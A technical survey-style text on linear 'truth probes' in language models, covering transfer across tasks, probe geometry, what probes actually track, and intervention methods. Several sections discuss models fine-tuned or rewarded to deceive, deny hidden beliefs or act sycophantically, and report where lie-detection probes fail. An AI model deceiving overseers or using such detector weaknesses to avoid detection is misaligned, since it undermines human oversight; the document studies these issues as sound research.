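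Their results also show that a model can answer a negated prompt wrongly even when it has processed the negation correctly internally. Llama-3.1-8B preferred the right answer for only 50.5% of negated prompts, compared with 95.2% of affirmative ones. Yet adding the negation shifted its preference in the right direction 97.4% of the time. Disabling attention from a certain layer onwards raised accuracy on negated prompts to 67.8%, which suggests that late layers favour the answer to the affirmative prompt.

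### Counting and arithmetic

*Cities* and *neg_cities* each require the model to recall one fact. Poulis and colleagues built nine tasks to find out what happens when a statement takes more steps to check. They made false equations by changing the correct result by at most ten, so that the errors weren't obvious.

| Task | Example | Statements | Where truth becomes readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | Paris is in France | 1,594 | early to middle layers |
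| One negated fact | Paris is not in Australia | 1,594 | early to middle layers |
| Two facts joined by "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany | 1,594 | early to middle layers |
| Counting among two cities | exactly two of two cities are in France | 2,000 | early to middle layers |
| Counting among five cities | exactly two of five cities are in Germany | 2,000 | late layers |
| Counting for two countries among six cities | exactly two are in Germany and one in Greece | 2,000 | late layers |
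| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | 1,000 | late layers |
| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | 1,000 | late layers |
| Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 | 1,000 | late layers |

Probes transferred well to new subjects but much less well to tasks with more steps. At layer 25, probes fitted to one-operation equations had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three tasks that require only recall. A probe fitted to counting among two cities scored 0.57 on counting among five, while a new probe fitted to the five-city task reached 0.82. Truth was therefore linearly readable in the harder task, but along a different direction.

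The two-city task may not involve counting. Poulis and colleagues point out that a model can solve it by comparing each city with the country, as it would for two facts joined by "and". A probe could then have learned to respond to how well the cities match the country. That works for "exactly two of two" but not for "exactly two of five", where three matches make the statement false. They varied the length of the list and fitted a new probe for each length. The AUROC fell from about 1 with two cities to about 0.8 with three, and changed little as the list grew to five.

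Performance declined similarly on arithmetic. Probes fitted to equations with one operation did much worse on two operations and worse still on three, and those fitted to two operations stayed below 0.65 on three. This result is harder to interpret than the counting result, because truth may be barely readable in the hardest equations. With one of the prompts tested, even a probe fitted to three-operation equations reached only 0.59 on that task.

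The probes failed on harder statements in all four models tested, two Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and two Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion. But harder statements are also longer in these datasets, so length may contribute to the failures. The probes also read only the last token, and the models might store intermediate results elsewhere.

### Asking the model to judge

All of these results come from statements presented alone. Poulis and colleagues also placed each statement between the question "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:", and fitted new probes at the colon. For the three recall tasks, the new readout vectors were almost perpendicular to the old ones. For counting and arithmetic, the two sets were more alike in the last layers. Vectors fitted under differently worded instructions were very similar, even though some instructions asked for "True" or "False"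 and others for "Yes" or "No".

In control tests, replacing the colon with a full stop made little difference, so the change doesn't come from reading a different punctuation mark. Keeping the question but dropping "Answer:" left the vectors close to those for plain statements. Putting unrelated words or "Read the following sentence" before the statement, with "Answer:" after it, turned the vectors, but less than a question about correctness did. The largest change therefore required both a request to judge the statement and a cue to reply, perhaps because the activation at that point also reflects the verdict the model is about to give.

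A probe can transfer even when the truth direction has changed. When the researchers applied probes fitted to plain statements to the instructed activations, the AUROC for single facts and negated facts fell sharply only in certain layers, although the cosines were low through most of the network. The AUROC for the counting tasks fell a lot at every depth. For arithmetic, the largest drop was for single operations at layer 12, where the original probe reached only about 0.65 on its own task.

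Instructions also improved some transfers. Probes fitted to one operation went from 0.96 to 1.0 on the recall tasks, and those fitted to two operations went from weak transfer to 0.96. In the Gemma models, probes fitted to the counting tasks improved instead. No instruction made the probes work on the harder counting tasks. Two studies of the same model can therefore report different amounts of transfer without contradicting each other if one uses plain statements and the other asks the model for a verdict.

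### Fitting one vector to many datasets

If a vector fitted to one dataset picks up that dataset's peculiarities, a more varied training set should help. Liu and colleagues tested this with 49 datasets. They trained on 41 and tested on the other eight, which came from three other kinds of task (answering short questions, summarising and completing sentences). Each example is a text with a correct or incorrect answer. The table gives the average accuracy on the eight test datasets for LLaMA-2-7B-chat.

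| Training data | Logistic regression | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA only | 54.4% | 50.7% |
| 41 datasets from other tasks | 69.2% | 70.5% |
| The 41, plus other datasets of the same task | 71.4% | 69.5% |
| All of these, plus examples from the test dataset | 79.1% | 71.6% |

A probe fitted to TruthfulQA alone was nearly useless on other datasets. Training on a varied set raised accuracy to about 70%, compared with 64.8% from asking the model directly whether the answers were correct. The variety of datasets mattered more than the number of examples, since ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800. In Mistral-7B, the difference-in-means probe reached 77.1% accuracy. Liu and colleagues take these results as support for a "universal truthfulness hyperplane".

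The evidence for a single direction is weaker than that name suggests. The probe reads attention heads from several layers, so its hyperplane doesn't correspond to one direction in the residual stream. Logistic regression also scored almost eight points higher when its training data included examples from the test dataset, so the shared vector misses a good deal of readable information.

Azizian and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested three models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters on seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic word problems. Probes fitted to one general-knowledge dataset worked on the others, but those for biology and mathematics transferred poorly. Probes trained on six datasets did substantially worse on the seventh than probes trained on the seventh itself. A more complex probe, which could send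 each activation to one of 16 small networks, did no better than a linear one.

A probe fitted to all seven datasets at once performed almost as well as the seven separate probes, and so did the sum of the separate readout vectors. Neither result is evidence for a shared direction, because a sum of unrelated directions can work on every dataset that contributed to it. Suppose that going from false to true adds (1, 0, 0) in one dataset and (0, 1, 0) in another. Each vector gives a gap of 0 between true and false statements in the other dataset, but their sum, (1, 1, 0), gives a gap of 1 in both. In a third dataset, where truth adds (0, 0, 1), the sum gives a gap of 0. Distinguishing a general truth direction from a sum of specific ones therefore requires testing on a dataset left out of the fitting.

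Both studies ran that test but reached different conclusions about whether varied training data solves the problem. The difference is partly one of degree, because 70% accuracy on new tasks is better than guessing but well below what a dedicated probe can achieve. The studies also used different numbers of training datasets, 41 in one and six in the other.

Azizian and colleagues also use a different kind of label, the correctness of the model's own answers rather than the truth of statements in its input. The same model therefore wrote both the correct and the incorrect answers. For many of their datasets, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo write convincing false answers to contrast with the original correct ones. If machine-written answers share a style, a probe could use that style to pick out false answers across tasks, which would make transfer look better than it is. A fair comparison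 would use both kinds of label on the same questions and probe the same layer.

Poor transfer is a problem even when a detector only needs to be cautious. Azizian and colleagues tried to keep the false positive rate (the share of wrong answers accepted as correct) below 30% on an unseen task. With the ordinary threshold, the rate averaged 34%, and the probes detected 52% of correct answers. A stricter method for setting the threshold, designed for several tasks, lowered the rate to 9%, but the probes then detected only 24% of correct answers.

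### What a low cosine between probes means

Azizian and colleagues call the directions for different tasks orthogonal because most pairs of readout vectors had cosines below 0.5. This is a loose use of "orthogonal", since two random directions in the 3,584 dimensions of their main model typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Values of 0.3 or 0.4 would therefore indicate considerable similarity.

Two readout vectors can rank statements in almost the same order even when their cosine is near zero. Suppose an activation has three numbers that vary independently, the first with a standard deviation of 0.5 and the other two with a standard deviation of 0.01. The readout vectors (1, 5, 0) and (1, 0, 5) have a cosine of 1/26, or about 0.04, but their scores have a correlation of 0.99 because the last two numbers hardly affect them.

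*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* replaces the ordinary cosine with one that takes this variation into account:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A × w_BᵀΣw_B)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of all the test activations, not the within-class matrix used in Fisher's discriminant. The numerator is the covariance between the two sets of scores, so the whole expression is their correlation. Unlike the ordinary cosine, it stays the same under any change of coordinates.

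In Llama-3.3-70B, the adjusted cosine predicted the AUROC of transfers between datasets with an R² of 0.98, against 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. This is partly to be expected, because if a dataset's own probe is nearly perfect, any vector whose scores closely follow that probe's scores must also do well. The calculation also needs labels from the new dataset to fit a probe, so it can't replace the transfer test. Still, the result shows that nearly perpendicular readout vectors are weak evidence for separate kinds of truth. The poor AUROCs that Azizian and colleagues measured are much better evidence.

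### Different kinds of truth

The datasets in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* cover five kinds of truth: by definition, about the world, in logic, in fiction and in ethics. "Peter Pan can fly", for example, counts as true in fiction. A probe fitted to any one of the five worked well on the others, and one fitted to definitions reached an AUROC of 0.99 on facts about the world. The failures Poulis and colleagues found don't contradict this, because the five kinds of statement are mostly easy to check. But the way the researchers made the datasets may have improved the results. In four of the five, they made false statements by altering true ones, sometimes by adding "not", so a probe could have learned to treat "not" as a sign of falsehood in one dataset and used it in another.

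Transfer failed on two further datasets, with AUROCs of about 0.55. One contains *sycophantic* answers, in which the model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. The other contains true and false statements that follow an instruction to play a dishonest person, and it labels the true statements as lies because they go against the instruction. Neither dataset's labels are based on factual truth. For example, a sycophantic model may switch from a wrong answer to a correct one.

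With the dishonest role, the labels are the exact reverse of factual truth, so a vector that tracked only truth would have an AUROC near 0. The observed AUROC was 0.55, so the instruction disturbed the readout without simply reversing it. A probe fitted to the role-play data scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements.

A single probe trained on all the datasets did well on every one, and *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* concludes that general truth directions exist even where transfer between pairs fails. The example of the summed vectors shows why success on the training domains isn't enough to establish this. Calling the probe's vector a truth direction in the factual sense is also a problem, because to succeed it must score true statements lower than false ones on the role-play data and higher on ordinary facts. It must therefore measure something closer to whether the model is giving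 the expected kind of answer.

The transfer scores show that sycophancy shifts away from factual truth during later training. Probes fitted to four of the five kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic answers in the base versions of two Llama models, before the training that turns them into chat assistants. In the chat versions, the AUROC was 0.62 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.59 for the 8-billion-parameter one.

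### How many dimensions truth takes up

Studies have found from one to five or more truth dimensions, partly because they count different things. One approach is to fit a probe, remove its direction from the activations, fit another, and repeat. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* used this method to find five perpendicular directions that each separated true from false statements well in every domain the paper tested. After removing these and others shared by groups of domains, it found directions that worked in one domain and performed close to chance in the rest.

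There can be more such directions than dimensions the network uses for truth. Even when truth has only one representation vector, a direction perpendicular to the best readout vector can carry information about truth, as in the two-property example. Removing a readout direction removes the property only if the readout and representation vectors are suitably aligned.

Stronger evidence comes from a different removal method, LEACE, which changes the activations so that true and false statements of a chosen kind have the same average and a linear probe can't tell them apart. After one kind of truth was erased, probes for the other kinds still worked perfectly on their own statements, and they transferred to some of the remaining kinds but not to others. If going from false to true added the same vector for every kind of truth, erasing one kind would have erased them all, so truth must change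 the activations in more than one direction across these datasets. The differences between the directions could still be small, because a probe can work well using a weak component if the noise along it is weaker still.

A further dimension can appear when the labels include more than true and false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, fitted separate "is true" and "is false" directions in 16 models, with a third class for statements that are neither. The two directions weren't exact opposites. When there are only two classes, the readout for "false" can be the readout for "true" with its sign reversed, but the averages of three classes can form a triangle. If the triangle's sides are equal, the cosine between the directions from its centre to any two corners is −0.5.

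Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, instead count the directions that influence a model's answers. A *cone* is the set of all sums of several vectors with non-negative weights. In the larger models, they found cones with five perpendicular vectors along which interventions changed answers about simple facts. This is compatible with a successful one-dimensional readout, because several directions can influence an answer even if one is enough to read whether the statement is true.

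*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* argues that the number depends on what the model knows. It pairs each true statement with a false one that differs in a single word or name, and takes the direction along which the differences between their activations are largest. It then compares this single axis with a logistic probe that can use the whole activation. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the results were:

| Statements | Pairs | AUROC, single axis | AUROC, full probe | Difference |
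|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common facts the model knows | 45 | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| CounterFact, a set of often obscure facts | 250 | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| CounterFact mixed with TruthfulQA | 250 | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

The model correctly completed only 32% of a sample of CounterFact statements. The study interprets the wider gap on CounterFact as a sign that truth is spread over more directions when the model doesn't know the facts. But the gap grew by only 0.011, which is less than the study's estimated sampling error of about 0.022 for a single AUROC on 250 pairs. The increase to 0.203 for the mixture is much larger and is consistent with the other evidence that truth directions vary with the type of statement.

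Across 14 models with under four billion parameters, the link between the gap and knowledge is inconsistent. An earlier claim that the gap follows knowledge "every time" was withdrawn and replaced with the claim that it shrinks with knowledge within each model family. The study's figures include exceptions to this too. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2b completed slightly fewer of the facts than the base version (34% against 36%) but had a much smaller gap (0.007 against 0.098). The larger of two Granite models scored higher on knowledge than the smaller one but had a slightly wider gap.

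A gap between the axis and the full probe can arise without extra truth dimensions. Both methods produce a single readout vector, but the full probe can also turn its vector away from interfering properties.

The gap also depends on which token the activation is read from. In the study, leaving out the full stop and reading the activation at the last word reduced the average gap over six models from 0.094 to 0.016. Truth then looked almost one-dimensional, but the axis could partly reflect the last word itself. Consistent with this, the AUROC at the embeddings, before any layer had processed the sentence, was already 0.534 without the full stop, compared with 0.500 (chance) with it.

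## Truth, probability, belief and other things a probe may track

Transfer tests can rule out a property whose link with truth changes between datasets, but not one that matches the labels in every dataset tested. For example, they can rule out the association between city and country, because its link with truth changes when a statement contains "not". If truth and some other property agree on every labelled statement, fitting a probe to either gives the same w and τ, with the same accuracy, AUROC and histogram.

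*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes a game in which a probe can track the prescribed answer instead of the truth. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report correctly to an ally and wrongly to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the prescribed answer are identical, so a probe fitted only to ally trials could be tracking either. With a rival, they are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for the two labels must add up to 1. In a Gemma-2-9B model that had learned the game through rewards, the probe's AUROC on rival trials was 0.006 for the true bit and therefore 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe fitted to both kinds of trial, with the true bit as the label, reached 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's low score does not mean that the model had stopped representing the truth. The second probe had about twice as many training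 examples, which may explain part of the gain.

Only examples on which the candidate properties disagree can show which one a probe tracks, so each alternative to truth needs its own dataset. In Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared two probes, fitted under different system prompts, that were both 100% accurate on held-out ally trials. More ally trials wouldn't have revealed the difference between them, but on the same rival trials, one had an AUROC of 0.080 for the true bit and the other 0.986.

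### Probable text

Language models learn to predict text, so a probe may track how probable a statement is as text rather than whether it is true. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between the truth of their statements and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to them. The correlation is strongly positive for affirmative statements and negative for negated ones. For example, the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is "France", which makes the statement false.

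We can convert a correlation r into the accuracy of a rule that labels the more probable half of the statements true. If the log probabilities of true and false statements follow normal distributions with the same spread, that accuracy is about Φ(r/√(1 − r²)).

| Dataset | Correlation of truth with log probability | Approximate accuracy of "probable means true" |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.85 | 95% |
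| Spanish translations | 0.95 | 99.9% |
| Negated cities | −0.63 | 21% |
| Negated translations | −0.89 | 3% |

Text probability alone could therefore produce excellent results on the affirmative sets. Probes fitted to number comparisons classify more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly, but this doesn't show whether they track truth or probability. The negated translations can separate the two. *How High Is 0.6?* reports that difference-in-means probes fitted to *cities* and *neg_cities* classify these with 96% accuracy for LLaMA-2-13B and 99% for the 70B model. A classifier trained only on the wording of the same statements reached 50%.

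Marks and Tegmark also fitted probes to text probability. They had LLaMA-13B write 10,000 passages of up to 100 tokens and ended each with either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. The passages are not factual claims; one is a programmer's question that breaks off after "I have installed python 3.7 together". Probes trained to distinguish likely from unlikely endings worked on the Spanish translations but scored below chance on other datasets, especially those where truth and probability correlate negatively. The truth probes must therefore use something that the probability probes lack.

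This second test is weaker than the first, because one odd word at the end of a passage may affect the activations differently from an implausible claim. But the first test doesn't rule out a probe that fits all four datasets by treating probable statements as true when "not" is absent and improbable ones as true when it is present. Ruling that out requires false statements that are probable and don't contain "not".

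In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues made Llama 3.3 70B assign higher probability to wrong answers than to right ones. They did this by first showing it questions with wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewarded those answers. A probe fitted to affirmative and negated statements about cities and Spanish words still ranked correct answers above incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.982. Text probability is therefore a poor explanation for what this probe tracks.

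### Common opinion

Statements on which experts and the public differ could separate truth from common opinion, which the uncontroversial statements that Marks and Tegmark chose can't do:

| | Widely believed | Not widely believed |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | Paris is in France. | Male platypuses are venomous. |
| **False** | The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. | Paris is in Japan. |

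Datasets like *cities* contain only the top left and bottom right kinds. To test whether a probe tracks truth or common opinion, we can fit w to those, freeze it and score the other two kinds. A truth probe should rank the platypus statement above the one about the Great Wall, and a probe for common opinion should do the reverse. Fitting a new probe to the misconceptions wouldn't test this, because the training labels would determine which statement it ranks higher.

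Even this test is hard to interpret, because people often write down popular misconceptions, so the false statements may also be the more probable text. The model may also have learned a misconception as fact, in which case a probe that tracked the model's own view would fail in the same way as one that tracked public opinion.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that a probe separating falsehoods people believed in past eras from other falsehoods is nearly perpendicular to the truth probe. This is some evidence that the truth probe doesn't simply track what people believed, though comparing its scores for the two kinds of falsehood would be a stronger test than the low cosine between the probes. According to the paper, its truth probes may track coherence or likelihood.

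### A speaker's belief and the expected answer

One speaker's opinion is easier to separate from truth than public opinion is, because an experimenter can specify it. Farquhar and colleagues added a character called Alice's opinions to movie reviews, and these opinions misled probes fitted without labels. Von Klinski and colleagues ran a similar test on probes fitted with labels. Their prompts describe a character who privately holds a false belief, such as "Nora believes 7 × 6 = 13", and say that the character may or may not express it. A probe that tracks the character's belief will rank the wrong answer above the right one.

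They also tested whether probes track obedience to instructions. One prompt asks for the sum of 7 and 6, with the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, while the incorrect one, "[11]", follows it. The table gives AUROCs for correctness in Llama 3.3 70B, so a probe that tracked truth alone would score 1 in every column.

| What the probe was fitted to | Wrong answer is more probable | Wrong answer matches a speaker's belief | Wrong answer follows the instruction |
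|---|---|---|---|
| Plain true and false statements | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements as replies in a chat | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Statements plus questions with instructions to answer wrongly | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

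The first row is the most relevant to plain factual statements. That probe passes the probability test, but in the last column it scores a random wrong answer above a random correct one 93% of the time. Its training statements came without instructions, so nothing in the labels separated "true" from "what the context calls for".

Von Klinski and colleagues fitted the probe in the last row to data that does separate them. They added yes-or-no questions with an instruction such as "always answer with No" where the correct answer was "Yes", supplied both answers, and labelled each by whether it was factually correct. The wrong answers complied with the instruction and received more than 99% of the probability. The probe's perfect scores on the first and third tests are unsurprising because its training data targeted those two rivals. Good scores on all three tests also don't rule out other rivals.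 In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three, but had an AUROC of 0.171 on true and false answers placed after a prompt to play a character who denies basic facts.

### The model's own belief

When a model has learned something false, a probe fitted to facts might track either the fact or the model's belief. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) argue in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that neither of the usual ways to fit a probe can isolate belief, even if models have beliefs.

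They argue first that fitting a probe for belief with truth labels requires statements that the model is in a position to know and that people can label with confidence. This excludes claims such as "We are morally responsible for our choices" or predictions about the effect of a minimum wage. Among the remaining statements, truth coincides with many other properties, including "true and easily verified online", "true or asserted in textbooks" and "accepted by the scientific community". Adding negations or other sentence forms rules out some of these alternatives, but ruling out all of them would require statements that nobody can label reliably. Labelling errors add to the problem. One of the datasets they examined contains the sentence that humans have five senses, which isn't clearly true. If it is labelled "true", a probe for common opinion matches the label and a perfect truth probe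 may not.

The second part concerns methods without labels, such as contrast-consistent search, which look for scores that behave like probabilities. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that for any statement x and any property P,

Pr(x and P(x)) + Pr(not x, or not P(x)) = 1

so the probabilities of "x is true and commonly believed" and of its denial are as coherent as those of x and its denial. Like the proof by Farquhar and colleagues, this shows that coherence doesn't single out truth, but it overstates the problem for a method that compares x with "not x". Take the pair "The Great Wall is visible from the Moon" and "The Great Wall is not visible from the Moon". Neither is both true and commonly believed, so a probe for that property would give both a probability near 0 and incur a large consistency loss. "Believed by most people" would give 1 and 0, which satisfies the criterion perfectly.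 Contrast pairs built from misconceptions would thus eliminate the first rival but not the second.

Their third point applies even to a perfectly accurate probe. Suppose someone forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they aren't his beliefs, and he buys shares based on his own predictions. Likewise, a probe can extract correct answers from activations that the model uses differently or not at all.

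Some critics argue that a system trained only to predict the next word has no beliefs to find. Levinstein and Herrmann disagree, because tracking truth may be a good way to predict text. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) demonstrates this incentive with artificial data. Each training sequence contains two subjects with their attributes, which are either both correct or both replaced at random. A model that infers from the first pair whether the sequence is accurate can better predict the second attribute, and truth becomes linearly separable in its activations. The design rules out style, topic and word frequency as alternative explanations, but the model may be representing the reliability of the whole text rather than the truth of the first pair, since the two always coincide in this data.

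### What would count as belief

In a follow-up, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out four requirements, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** the readout is mostly right about things the model should know.
- **Coherence:** it gives consistent answers for negations, combinations and rephrasings.
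- **Uniformity:** the same readout works across subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on the representation to produce its output.

They accept that accuracy or coherence alone can't rule out the other properties a probe may track, but they hope that few properties besides belief meet all four requirements. A practical advantage of coherence is that testing it requires no truth labels. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a readout shouldn't call both "even" and "odd" true. The evidence is most mixed for uniformity, because probes transfer poorly to counting, arithmetic and other harder tasks. They consider uniformity a pragmatic requirement, because a model could track truth differently for each subject, but researchers would then have trouble reading its beliefs about anything new.

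Another reply is to test directly whether probes track belief or fact. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) fitted linear probes to correct and incorrect answers from three question sets, then applied them to the models' own answers. Yang and Jia kept a wrong answer only if the model contradicted it when asked separately. For instance, a model might name Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City, but give her actual birthplace when asked where she was born. The models rarely took such answers back. Llama-3.1-8B did so for 26% of the wrong answers in one dataset and 15% in the other.

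The probes' scores predicted whether a model would retract its answer much better than whether the answer was correct. This is hard to explain if the probes track only factual correctness, so Yang and Jia describe them as tracking a momentary belief. But that belief conflicts with the same model's answer to a simpler question a moment later, so "the model's belief" doesn't specify a single label either. *Not One Belief* (2026) found something similar in conversations with Qwen2.5-7B. A probe fitted to the model's first answer and then frozen tracked the answer the model kept after the user replied.

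Researchers can also create the conflict through training. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes models fine-tuned on synthetic documents that assert false facts. Truth probes classified some of these implanted falsehoods as genuine knowledge, even when the researchers trained a probe specifically to tell the two apart. A probe that measured truth in the world would have classified them as false. When the specially trained probe did identify implanted facts, it relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and "normalness", so a low score for an implanted fact doesn't necessarily mean that the model disbelieves it.

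*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* proposes defining the labels by what the model has learned. A statement counts as true for a model if what it has learned makes the statement sufficiently probable, false if it makes the negation sufficiently probable, and neither otherwise. Ordinary two-way probes lack the third category and often assign its statements to one of the other two with confidence. The definition suits a study of belief, but applying it requires an independent way to determine what the model has learned.

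### Detectors tested on checked beliefs

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. If researchers fine-tune a model to say that the sky is green, it may still represent the sky as blue, it may have come to represent it as green, or it may have learned the sentence as a reflex. Only the first case is a lie, but the output is the same in all three, so identifying a lie requires an independent check of what the model believes. The study surveyed seven families of models that others had trained to deceive. In most of them, it found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs attributed to them, so the "lie" labels in earlier tests may have been wrong.

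In the first of the two kinds of test that the study compared, a prompt tells the model to lie about trivia that it answers correctly under a neutral prompt. Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

In the second, the researchers fine-tuned 13 models to act on a hidden belief and deny it when asked. For example, some treat the user as a woman but claim not to know the user's gender. The researchers kept only responses in which the model's written reasoning stated the belief. They also tested some of the models on new tasks that involve the belief indirectly, such as translating "I was very pleased" into French, where the adjective depends on the speaker's gender. The models built on Qwen 3.5 27B used the intended gender in 60% of such cases, and those built on Qwen 3.6 27B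 did so in 78%.

Three of the detectors, two of which read activations, did much worse on these models than on prompted lies. The table gives medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, checked beliefs | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, checked beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe fitted to facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
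| Probe on the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier on answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Part of the first probe's fall comes from its threshold. If the scores for lies and honest answers followed normal curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.75 would allow a balanced accuracy of about 68%, well above the observed 52%. The rest of the fall comes from the probe ranking lies above honest answers less reliably. The labels matter to this part because a lie in the prompted test always follows a prompt that calls for one, so a detector can do well by tracking the effect of such prompts.

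Cooney and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning caused the detectors' poor performance by giving ordinary models the gender instructions in a prompt. The first and third detectors were still near chance, so they failed to generalise to this kind of lie even without fine-tuning. The "Did you lie?" probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its decline.

The fourth detector, a language model that reads the written reasoning, reached 0.82 on the checked beliefs. But the researchers had used the same reasoning to decide which responses to include, so the labels were biased in its favour. Cooney and colleagues see this as part of a general circularity. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection, so a test set can contain only lies that some method can already detect. Some of their labels may still be wrong,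 so even a perfect detector might score below 100%.

### A sentence about the probe itself

Jansma (2026), in *Truth is not a direction*, argues that no probe can capture truth completely, however good its data. The argument adapts a theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski, which states that no sufficiently expressive language can define truth for all its own sentences. Fix a model, a readout vector w and a threshold τ, and consider the sentence:

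"This probe labels this sentence false."

A probe that labels a sentence true only when its score is above τ will mislabel a sentence stating that its own score is not above τ. If the score is above τ, the probe labels the sentence true, but the sentence is false. If the score is not above τ, the probe labels the sentence false, but the sentence is true.

This is not a paradox for a fixed probe, although Jansma calls it one. The score is a definite number that anyone with the model can compute, so the sentence is either true or false, and the probe labels it incorrectly. By contrast, "This sentence is not true" leads to a contradiction whether we call it true or false. A second probe could correctly label the sentence about the first probe, but someone could then write another such sentence about the second.

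The argument applies equally if the sentence mentions the verdict of a nonlinear probe, a lookup table or a panel of experts instead of the direction w, so it is no evidence against linear representation in particular. Letting the probe abstain doesn't help much. If it abstains, it hasn't labeled the sentence false, so the sentence is false and the probe has failed to label it correctly.

Graded truth values don't remove the problem either. If truth can take any value from 0 to 1 and negation turns v into 1 − v, then "This sentence is not true" has the consistent value ½. But "This sentence has a truth score below 0.5" has no consistent value, because any score below 0.5 would make it wholly true and any other score would make it wholly false. Jansma notes that allowing only claims that vary continuously with the score excludes such sentences, but makes the language less expressive.

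Jansma also tried the attack on Qwen3.5-4B, with a probe fitted to 120 sentences. The probe labelled 94% of 36 held-out sentences correctly, but its scores for sentences about its own output were widely scattered. The scatter doesn't strengthen the proof, because any score would have been wrong. The probe scored "This sentence is written in English" correctly, so self-reference alone wasn't the difficulty.

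Every probe is therefore wrong about at least one sentence, and in fact about many, since adding "and Paris is in France" to the sentence above produces another. The sentences this argument produces all describe the probe, either openly or through an arithmetical formula that encodes its computation. The argument doesn't limit how accurate a probe can be on statements that don't describe it, such as "The city of Paris is in Japan". Jansma's probe made its held-out errors on ordinary arithmetic, such as "five times seven is thirty-five", and better data or a different layer might correct those.

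## Whether the network uses the direction

A readout vector can work even when no later layer uses the property it reads, as with the random layer that Hänni and colleagues studied. Researchers test whether the network uses the property by intervening on the activations in three ways.

### Patching, steering and removal

*Patching* copies an activation from one run of the model into another and lets the later layers run as usual. Marks and Tegmark used it to locate truth information. They ran the model on the Chicago prompt, whose last statement is false, and replaced an activation h_F with h_T, the activation at the same layer and token position in the Toronto prompt, whose last statement is true.

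Patching replaces all d numbers, so it transfers the city along with the truth value. It can show that the activation at some location matters, but not which direction within it does. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* draws the same distinction between finding where a model stores information and testing whether a particular direction affects its output. To patch a single direction, given by a vector ŵ of length 1, one can copy only the component along it:

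h_F + (ŵ·h_T − ŵ·h_F)ŵ

The Chicago activation then has the Toronto activation's score, and everything perpendicular to ŵ stays the same.

*Steering* adds a multiple of a fixed vector v to an activation h, giving h + αv. A positive α should make the model treat a false statement as true, and a negative α should do the reverse. In the two-property example, adding the truth vector (1, 0) to the activation of a false on-topic statement, (0.6, 0.8), gives (1.6, 0.8), the activation of a true on-topic statement.

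*Removal*, also called ablation, deletes an activation's component along a direction. If ŵ is the readout vector divided by its length, the new activation is

h − (ŵ·h)ŵ

Removing the readout direction ŵ from an activation h leaves h − (ŵ·h)ŵ. Because ŵ·ŵ = 1, the new score is ŵ·h − (ŵ·h)(ŵ·ŵ) = 0 for every statement. The readout vector (1, −0.75) has length 1.25, so ŵ = (0.8, −0.6). A true off-topic statement has the activation (1, 0) and the score 0.8, and removal changes its activation to (1, 0) − 0.8 × (0.8, −0.6) = (0.36, 0.48). A false off-topic statement stays at (0, 0). A later layer that reads truth with (1, −0.75) now gets 0 for both statements, but one that reads it with (1, 0) still gets 36% of the original difference.

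Setting a score to zero can also move it far outside the range that later layers normally receive, as it would if the model's scores usually lie between 4 and 6. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which studies the direction that distinguishes one language from another, avoids this by setting the score to its average instead. The formula becomes h − (ŵ·(h − μ))ŵ, where μ is the mean activation.

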